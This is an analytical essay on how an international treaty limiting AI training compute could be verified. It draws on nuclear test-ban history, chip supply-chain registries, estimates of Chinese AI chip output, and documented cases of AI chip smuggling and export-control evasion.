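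The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Daley summarises a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed in place and easy to recognise. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Biotechnology is therefore harder to check from outside, and inspecting it from inside exposes more secrets because it is so integrated with ordinary industry.

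A cluster of AI chips is a fixed industrial installation that uses a lot of power, but it may do commercial work, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military computing on the same machines. Daley notes that inspectors measuring a training run could find out how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

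### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. It had lowered its proposal from 20 inspections a year in 1960 to seven, according to a chronology in TIME, while Nikita Khrushchev offered three.

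According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified events in the Soviet Union each year and thought that intelligence might rule out as many as half of them. The memorandum also says that turning an experimental fusion device into even a limited weapon would take six or eight tests. Suppose that 25 events remained, that six were secret tests, and that inspectors picked sites at random and recognised every test site they visited. Three inspections would have had a 58 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have had a 90 per cent chance. If only one of the 25 events had been a test, the chances would have been 12 and 28 per cent.

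The choice between three and seven inspections therefore depended on which violation mattered. Foster thought the Soviets might get away with one or a few small tests, but not with a meaningful series. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought six to ten inspections would be enough to "foreclose a significant test", according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). CIA director John McCone disagreed. He believed the Soviets could hide a whole series and learn something useful from it if they planned carefully and used several locations.

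Khrushchev regarded more than three inspections as spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, proposed accepting three inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union and adding two that could be used only in the Kurile Islands. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuriles and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets, and Wiesner thought his plan would deter cheating as well as five inspections anywhere. A chip treaty could similarly allow more visits to commercial data centres than to ones that do military work, although a cheater could then move its forbidden run to the military sites.

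On 15 July 1963, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without entering each other's territory. Nuclear powers conducted more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

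Daley explains the failure by citing Nancy Gallagher, a historian of verification, who argues that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable standards, but politicians choose what counts as "adequate" within that range. Some of them also exploit real uncertainties. For example, a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban made the most generous assumptions about how well this would work, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. A study of verification published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, similarly concludes that there is no general answer to how much verification is enough, and that states have to negotiate it for each agreement.

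Governments have sometimes accepted treaties with almost no verification. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no permanent inspection body. Talks on adding one failed, which Daley attributes partly to the technology and partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. When anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, other states had no inspectors to send under the convention, and outsiders could not establish the cause until relations improved.

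In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The Biological Weapons Convention got about 19, while START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at about 59. The team chose the weights themselves during a two-day research event, and the scores measure what the treaties provide for, not how much cheating anyone caught. They found that politics explained the outliers better than the danger of the weapons did. Washington and Moscow could each demand strict checks of the other, and agreements with many parties were generally weaker. That is a reason to start with a treaty between the United States and China, though it would leave out other countries that make or host chips.

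### The case that AI cannot be verified

Some sceptics think even the Biological Weapons Convention is too hopeful a comparison. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) argues that the nuclear inspectorate works because bomb-makers need enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, which it can inspect. Their tests also shake the ground. Makers of biological weapons leave fewer traces, but suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and outsiders might notice large trials or a vaccination campaign.

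Koonin thinks AI offers nothing equivalent. A data centre that trains a dangerous model has the same chips as one that forecasts the weather, and someone who rents computing power doesn't need a building. Developers publish their methods, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. Koonin adds that AI brings military power as well as better medicine and higher productivity, so governments will be more tempted to cheat on AI limits than on, say, carbon limits, and less able to defend them at home.

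*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) favours arms control but draws a similar contrast. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked identical. Researchers have no comparable measurement that everyone would accept as showing what harm an AI system might do.

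Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, are more concerned with who would cheat. They expect American companies to obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. In the terms used above, p would be high in the United States, where employees can talk to journalists and sue, and low in China. A treaty would then slow the leader and help the country trying to catch up. They also call meaningful verification against an adversary almost impossible. They note that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this claim. They would rather the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access.

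One of Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples supports a different conclusion. They acknowledge that other governments knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles. Those governments did nothing effective about it because they lacked the will to punish Germany. Dodge and Hochberg's worry about unequal compliance is more serious, because it means that inspectors must be able to catch cheating without help from a free press or independent courts, and the standard has to be set for the country where that is hardest. If access is mutual, the United States would have to open its own sites to the same degree, including sites where whistleblowers might have been enough.

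### What a large cluster cannot hide

The best reply to Koonin is that a chip treaty would control hardware, and large amounts of hardware are hard to hide. As Daley says, a training cluster with thousands of advanced chips is a physical installation that needs power, cooling and networking. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. That is a large industrial load, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would require it for most of a year. Dodge and Hochberg themselves call hardware the most visible chokepoint. The strict export controls they want, which would extend to chips already sold, would also require someone to track the chips.

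Whether this reply answers Koonin's objection depends on where a treaty sets its compute limit, as his own example shows. He says that from outside, training a model with 70 billion parameters on a rented cluster is indistinguishable from forecasting the weather. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. A thousand H100s could do that in six months on less than a megawatt. The draft treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP would have to catch this run, so his objection to that treaty is strong. The proposals that set the limit at 10^27 FLOP would not need to catch it.

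Koopmanschap and Barten assume that outsiders could detect a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents. They caution that this figure comes from a single analysis, that the analysis does not establish how small a site could be found, and that researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. If the figure is roughly right, a state with a hidden cluster just below that size would need about eight years to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run, but only about 290 days for 10^26 and three days for 10^24. Detecting sites by their physical footprint would therefore make a high limit on training compute fairly easy to enforce, but would do little to enforce a low one.

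It also does little to show what a visible data centre is computing, and it doesn't help once someone has copied the finished weights or when better methods let developers reach the same capability with a smaller training run. Koonin is right that software is nearly impossible to inspect from outside, and a treaty on chips can only make AI software harder to produce. By his own argument, the narrow agreements he would accept, such as bans on using AI to design biological weapons or attack nuclear command systems, seem harder to verify, because they restrict what people do with models and give inspectors even less to observe. He supports them because fewer people would lose by them, so governments would have less reason to cheat.

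If a treaty is signed soon, inspectors can make up for much of what outsiders cannot see. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. This is technically plausible, but it would require governments to accept more of the kind of inspection that Khrushchev refused.

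### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

People who want to build the tools first hope that technology will let states prove compliance while revealing less. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that improved monitoring does not always make arms control easier, because the same information can give a rival a military advantage. Daley applies this to AI, using the example of a treaty that would have the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let monitors check it.

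Better data analysis can widen the disagreement between two governments over how closely to verify a treaty. Suppose chips in each country periodically report their total use. A single report discloses little, but a rival with good AI systems could combine years of reports with satellite images, power data, job advertisements and shipping records to work out when a laboratory runs its experiments or how often its machines fail. It could also store the data and analyse them again later with better systems. A government that expects this will offer less data. Its rival is then less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the treaty in the rival country use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which the first government finds even more threatening.

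In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Daley fears that AI will lower the maximum level of access that states consider safe faster than it helps them reach the minimum they need. That could happen, but it is a conjecture about governments that have not yet tried to negotiate. Rivals already collect satellite images and shipping records without a treaty, so Daley's concern should be judged by how much the treaty's own reports would add to this information. Daley accepts that remote sensors can sometimes replace inspectors inside sensitive buildings.

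Daley proposes making the reports "filterable", so that the inspected state can check what monitors collected, kept and passed on, but does not claim that anyone has shown this to work against a hostile government. Daley also proposes that the two sides test possible evasions together, with agreed assumptions and stated margins of error, before either commits to a negotiating position. Seismologists spent two decades doing something similar for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. For AI, Daley wants short, repeated rounds of testing, which could begin before a treaty as national or unofficial exercises.

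## Counting existing chips and tracking new ones from the factory

Inspectors can tell that chips are missing only if they know how many there should be. A treaty would therefore begin with each party declaring the AI chips on its territory on an agreed date. The declaration would list every chip's type, serial number, owner and site, and would have to include chips in warehouses and on lorries as well as in racks.

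Scher and Thiergart propose locating AI chips once, through declarations and visits, and then monitoring them, at first with security cameras in the data centres. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because few companies make the chips, and because many small sites may eventually be able to train a model together as if they were one large site.

### Checking the opening declaration

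Inspectors would need to check a declaration in two directions. In one direction, they could pick serial numbers at random from the list and look for each chip at the site. If 5 per cent of the listed chips are missing, a random sample of 45 has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 per cent are missing, the sample has to be about 230 for the same chance.

Checking chips against a party's own list can find chips that were listed and then moved, but not chips that were never listed, and a government planning to cheat would leave its secret chips off the list. To find unlisted chips, inspectors have to start from the sellers' records, for instance by taking a sample of the chips that Nvidia sold to buyers in the country and asking where each one is now. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest also using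 customs data and bank records of large hardware purchases, but point out that a state can get around customs data by using old chips or making its own.

A chip missing from the initial declaration is hard to find later, because inspectors don't expect to see it at any site and nobody asks for proof of where it is or what it has been computing. Every later count also starts from the initial figure, so the records could be consistent each year even with the hidden chips left out.

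### What outsiders can already count

The best public substitute for a declaration is the estimate of chip sales that Epoch AI, a research institute, makes from company accounts, analysts' reports and news. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's figures to put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could assign 15.7 million of these to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

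These chip counts are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million, and a New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts the figure for Chinese companies at 1.16 million. The number of physical chips is smaller, because a new chip counts as several H100s.

The total also includes chips that had been sold but not yet installed. Epoch estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. The other 4 to 8 million were somewhere between the seller and a working data centre. A declaration that covered only working data centres would have missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the world's stock.

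A 5 per cent error in a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about a million, enough for ten clusters of 100,000, each able to finish a 10^27 FLOP training run within a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has much wider margins, with most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals extending a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Its estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon's own chips, and they do not subtract chips that owners have retired.

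Estimates of who owns the chips are also inexact. Nvidia discloses roughly what share of its data centre revenue comes from its biggest customers. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that share among Microsoft, Meta and the other big customers, then checks the result against each company's equipment spending. Nobody has tracked individual chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the ownership figures do not cover location. In a separate project, Epoch had identified the data centres holding about 15 per cent of the total, or 3 million H100-equivalents.

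Treaty inspectors with access to company ledgers should get far better counts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone owns about a quarter. Inventories of these five companies would therefore cover most of it. The rest would take much more work to count, because it belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses with their own clusters.

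The stock is also growing fast. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the major chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. If that is right, a 5 per cent error in counting the stock will soon be more than two million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents are only 5.9 million physical chips, so about 26,000 chips missing from its 2026 output would be enough for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

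### From the wafer to the rack

A factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking thin memory dies, which lets the chip read data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. Server makers install the packaged chips in servers, which data centre operators put in racks.

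| Stage | Main companies | What inspectors could count | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, the only maker of EUV machines | Machines delivered, moved and serviced | Gives only a loose ceiling on chip output |
| Logic dies | TSMC, for almost all advanced dies | Wafers started and working dies, by customer | The same factories make phone and PC chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks shipped, by customer | Some AI chips use other memory |
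| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips, with serial numbers | China has its own packaging firms |
| Server assembly | Many server makers | Chips matched to servers | Resellers and distributors |
| Installation | Data centre operators | Chips in racks | Weeks or months after the sale |

Packaging looks like the best place to start a register of AI chips. Epoch AI found that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies. An inspector in a wafer factory would mostly see parts for phones and computers, while nearly everything that leaves an advanced packaging line is an AI chip. Packaging also joins separate parts into one object that can carry one serial number. Afterwards the chips spread out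 through server makers and distributors, which handle a significant share of Nvidia's sales.

A registry would record each chip when it leaves the packaging plant, then every change of owner or site until the chip is destroyed. If both seller and buyer had to report each transfer, a false report by one would not match the other's. Wasil and colleagues cite an American law that requires drug companies to trace certain prescription medicines package by package. Koopmanschap and Barten also propose refusing by default any transfer out of the monitored system, and stopping production at any factory whose output inspectors could not track.

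### Balancing the books

Once the registry is running, inspectors can test it with a simple identity:

opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements = closing stock

Suppose a country declares a million H100s, makes none, imports 400,000 during the year, exports 50,000 and retires 30,000. It should end the year with 1,320,000. If inspectors find 1,290,000, then 30,000 are missing, about enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days. The calculation can't identify the cause, which might be late paperwork, unrecorded chip failures, theft or a secret cluster, so somebody has to explain the difference.

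Retirements are the easiest inventory entry to fake, because an operator can report that chips have worn out and then sell them or move them elsewhere. Inspectors would have to watch the chips being destroyed or collect the remains. They would also have to reconcile the count for each chip model separately, because a total in H100-equivalents might not show that one new chip had replaced several old ones.

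The same method works on components, and Epoch AI has already tried it as an outsider, by estimating how much HBM the memory makers produced each quarter and subtracting what the four American designers used. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the unexplained remainder rose to about 38 per cent of supply in the last quarter of 2024, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new American controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to China that December.

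This is encouraging, because researchers with no access to any factory could detect a very large stockpile from the figures. They couldn't detect a small one, because the remainder also includes other chip designers, idle capacity and errors in the model. Epoch also trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones.

### What inspectors would need from four governments

Wasil and colleagues suggest that factory inspectors could identify the lithography machines, which indicate what kind of chip a plant can make, and use the number of machines or the floor area to calculate its maximum output. Inspectors could also take sample chips partway through production to check for any security features the treaty requires. They could even stay at a plant permanently, as the START I treaty allowed at certain missile facilities. But a tray of finished chips is much easier to smuggle out than a missile,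 so they would have to check production records as well as watch the gate.

Taiwan would have to disclose more than any other country. Inspectors would need TSMC's records of wafers, working dies and packaged chips, and the name of the real customer behind each order. These records would reveal unannounced products and yields (the share of dies that work), which chipmakers guard closely. China claims Taiwan and would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state. A separate arrangement might solve this, since the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in Taiwan even though Taiwan is not a member.

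South Korea would have to report the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks that SK Hynix and Samsung make and who buys them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that BIS announced its memory controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December, and that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in between. A similar gap in a treaty would invite the same rush, so the parties should freeze transfers on the day they announce the treaty, or count from an earlier date. The paper also describes how two firms, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with chips that did not work but carried usable HBM, which a registry would miss if it ignored defective chips.

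The Netherlands and Japan would have to report where chipmaking machines go, including when a buyer resells them. According to Patel and colleagues, in 2025 the two countries often matched new American equipment controls six months late or not at all, and neither had matching rules on re-export. A restricted machine could therefore reach China through a third country. CXMT, China's main memory company, was still buying the tools for making the vertical connections in HBM from Japanese suppliers.

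### The dies that Huawei got from TSMC

American rules bar TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei, yet Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC. They say Huawei has used shell companies to place orders with TSMC and probably still does for networking equipment. Each Ascend 910C chip contains two dies, so the supply was enough for at most about 1.45 million of them. According to Epoch, a teardown of a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, which supports at least part of this account.

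TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had made, but it did not know who the customer really was, so a count at the factory would not have exposed the scheme. A registry that followed the dies to the next stage might have exposed it, because millions of dies would never have turned up in any declared chip. To hide the gap, the customer would have had to invent a packaging plant, a product and buyers, all of which inspectors could have checked.

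### Counting what China makes for itself

Chinese production is the hardest to count. Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s on paper. The Institute for Progress estimates cited earlier imply only 150,000 to 400,000 for the same year. Different ways of converting between chips may account for part of the gap, which is one reason a treaty should include an agreed conversion table. Neither figure covers all of China's output. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that Epoch does not track, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026.

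Huawei's public statements don't settle the matter. In September 2026 it announced that customers had installed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C "super-nodes", according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. If each is the 384-chip system Huawei introduced in 2025, they contain about 384,000 chips. Patel and colleagues forecast 653,000 chips of this model for 2025 alone. The rest may be in ordinary servers or in storage, but outsiders have no list of the chips to check.

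If only supplier states joined the treaty, they could still learn a good deal about China's chip production. ASML knows which machines it has sold to China, Samsung and SK Hynix know how much memory they have shipped, and anyone who can buy one of Huawei's Ascend chips can take it apart. Patel and colleagues calculated that China's 13 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. They predicted in 2025 that, without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026.

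Huawei now seems likely to beat that forecast, partly by changing its chip design. Epoch thinks that about 750,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, which probably use slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity. Patel and colleagues had mentioned slower memory as an option but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. The 950PR is specialised for the stage of inference in which a model reads its input. Still, a treaty that counted AI chips by counting HBM would have missed half of Huawei's output.

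Supplier records will also become less useful. Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign dies and memory in 2026. After that, outside estimates will depend on how many wafers Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, uses for AI chips and how many of the dies work, neither of which appears in foreign companies' sales records.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, for phones as well as AI. If it secretly used one wafer in twenty for Huawei's Ascend 950, it could make the dies for a large number of extra chips. About 140 of these dies fit on a wafer, and each chip needs two. Roughly 750,000 extra chips a year would be possible if 30 per cent of the dies worked, and about 1.5 million if 60 per cent did. The 950 has half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so even the lower figure equals about 380,000 H100s, more than the 290,000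 needed to complete 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Huawei would also need memory and packaging for the extra chips, and its software would probably use less of their speed than Nvidia's does of its own chips.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the treaty's purpose. Epoch puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of its estimates. Supplier records may be good enough for several years if the parties want to preserve a rough balance of computing power, but an error of a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents is far too large if they want to prevent any forbidden training run.

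A smaller error would require China's consent to inspections at SMIC, CXMT, the packaging firms and Huawei's own factories. Inspectors would have to see what was on the wafers, probably through a permanent presence. Counting machines would not be enough, because Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. Inspectors would also have a growing number of plants to watch. Huawei is adding two whose ownership is unclear, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their combined output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today, so for now the greater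 risk is unreported output from known factories.

China would have a strong reason to refuse. Inspectors who learned SMIC's yields and memory supplies would also learn which American controls hurt most, and Washington could then tighten them. Under a less intrusive arrangement, inspectors would work only at the packaging plants, where they could count finished chips without seeing how many dies had failed. But they would not count unpackaged dies, which China could stockpile and turn into chips if it decided to leave the treaty.

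## Checking exported chips by paperwork and inspection

A register shows who bought each chip, but someone still has to check that the buyer has kept it. The closest thing to a test of such checks is the US effort since October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China. That effort has relied mostly on sellers' paperwork and occasional visits to buyers, and smugglers have evaded it on a large scale.

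### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and more than twice the 290,000 H100s needed to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 100 days. However, the smuggled chips went to many buyers and don't form one cluster.

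Epoch combined two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025. Epoch reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. The second starts from the number of dealers in China, where reporters found dozens offering restricted chips. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by each dealer's likely sales (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year), allowed for buyers who don't use dealers, and got about 700,000.

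The least certain input is the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch's central guess is 25 per cent, based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text, but a footnote puts the upper end at 60 per cent. If 150,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China, the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent, but less than 190,000 at 80 per cent.

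Two cases also make up about 250,000 of the H100-equivalents in Epoch's list, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro and the other a Singapore company, Megaspeed. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations in either case, and Epoch allows that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk give estimates of a similar size. These are limited support because Epoch took much of its dealer model from the think tank, and ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure.

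Nvidia long maintained that diversion was not a real problem. In 2025, while lobbying to sell more chips to China, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that buyers elsewhere were passing chips on and told lawmakers that customers "monitor themselves very carefully", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. In March 2026 two senators, Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, called such statements "materially false or misleading". Nvidia replied that it complies strictly with the rules and gives no service or support to diverted systems.

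Huang's position has become hard to defend. One of the men charged in the Super Micro case has since pleaded guilty, and a plea deal in a smaller case, Hao Global, covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. Lau and colleagues report that by late November 2026 Nvidia itself had announced that some overseas cloud providers must verify where its chips are.

### From a lawful sale to a buyer in China

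Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that use them. Others go through server makers such as Super Micro and Dell, or through a few large distributors that supply a loose worldwide network of resellers. To get chips to China, a smuggler needs a company in a third country that can pass as the final customer. That company orders the servers, takes delivery and ships them on through brokers. Epoch notes that selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the smuggler only has to hide the part of the journey outside China.

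C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found evidence of this route in public records. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $270,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 from little-known suppliers, which had bundled the chips into much larger contracts.

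Together these finds total about $15 million, while the alleged diversions in the biggest cases are worth billions. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so its total omits any that smugglers described as something else. Trade records show which routes smugglers take but don't reliably show how much they move.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company spun off from a Chinese gaming business, is much larger but less certain. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or somewhere Nvidia did not look.

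The official record is less detailed than the press coverage. According to a joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The following month, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singapore police, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and the joint statement announced no charges against it.

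Seventeen months passed between the visit and the blacklisting. If the missing chips had gone to one developer, that developer could have started and finished a 289-day training run in that time.

### Screening buyers and tracing documents

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks that the United States could have in place within about a year. They rate each check by how reliably it would catch state-backed buyers, companies that hide behind shell firms, and brokers who set up a business to smuggle chips. "High" means that all three would find the check difficult to evade, "medium" means that a sophisticated evader could defeat it, and "low" means that a moderately well-funded evader could defeat it without help. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and they did not test the checks.

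| Check | Who carries it out | Rating | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer screening | Exporter or accredited auditor | Medium | Little |
| Document tracing | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low | Little |
| On-site inspection | BIS or auditor | High | Entry to the site |
| Remote video | BIS or auditor, with the operator's staff | Medium | Cameras or a guided tour |
| Random return requests | BIS or auditor chooses; the owner ships | High | Temporary removal of chips |
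| Audits of cloud providers | Provider reports; BIS or auditor reviews | Medium | Customer and billing records |

To screen a buyer before a sale, the exporter collects the customer's registered name, the names of its owners and directors, its intended use of the chips and the installation address. The exporter's staff or outside auditors then check those names against American sanctions lists and trade blacklists, usually with software that maps who owns whom, and certify to BIS that they have resolved any warning signs. A second set of auditors would check that exporters had done this honestly. BIS would also compare the certificates with shipping records to find large customers that nobody had screened.

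Screening can find only connections that someone has already recorded. Until November 2026, a search of the Entity List would not have found Megaspeed, although Commerce had been investigating it since 2024. Because screening ends with the sale, a buyer can also pass it and forward the chips to someone else the next day.

Asking whether a customer could use what it orders may be more revealing. Prosecutors say the buyer in the Super Micro case had nowhere to run the huge number of servers it bought. BIS already tells exporters to treat an order out of proportion to the buyer's needs as a warning sign. Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to checking a customer's declared use against its line of business, because a front company can invent a plausible business. Such a company would have more trouble faking a building with tens of megawatts of power, and an auditor could confirm the supply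 with the electricity company.

In document tracing, an auditor follows the records for a random sample of chips from the factory to the buyer. The auditor first compares the export licence with the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement of who will use the chips. They then check the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's record of what arrived. If 400 chips left Taiwan and the warehouse recorded 320, someone must account for the other 80.

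Avellar and Grunewald give this check their lowest rating because people can forge any of these documents. The check also tends to stop at the first resale. Under American law, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does later unless they knew what it planned, and following the chips further would mean reading foreign companies' records. The researchers therefore see document tracing mainly as a way to confirm that American firms are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

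### The replica servers

An on-site inspection begins with the operator submitting its inventory of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors choose chips at random, read their serial numbers, photograph them and report any discrepancies. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check highly but would reserve it for risky exports because it takes so much labour. They also point out that although BIS has records of how many chips an exporter has sent to a customer over the years, most customers are not required to keep a current inventory.

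The Super Micro case shows how a smuggler might prepare for such a visit, though prosecutors have not yet had to prove their account at trial. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies the three men as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. They allegedly directed executives of an unnamed company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. According to prosecutors, the manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to this company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. Servers worth at least $510 million were allegedly sent this way in a few weeks of April and May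 2025.

The manufacturer's compliance staff became suspicious. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, recounts that they put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew, and that Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as if the buyer had enough data centre space.

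Prosecutors say the group filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones, for an audit in August 2025. The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection that December. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies in a rented warehouse, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes, and repacked everything. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The officers may not have been fooled, since the Department of Justice describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection and announced charges three months later.

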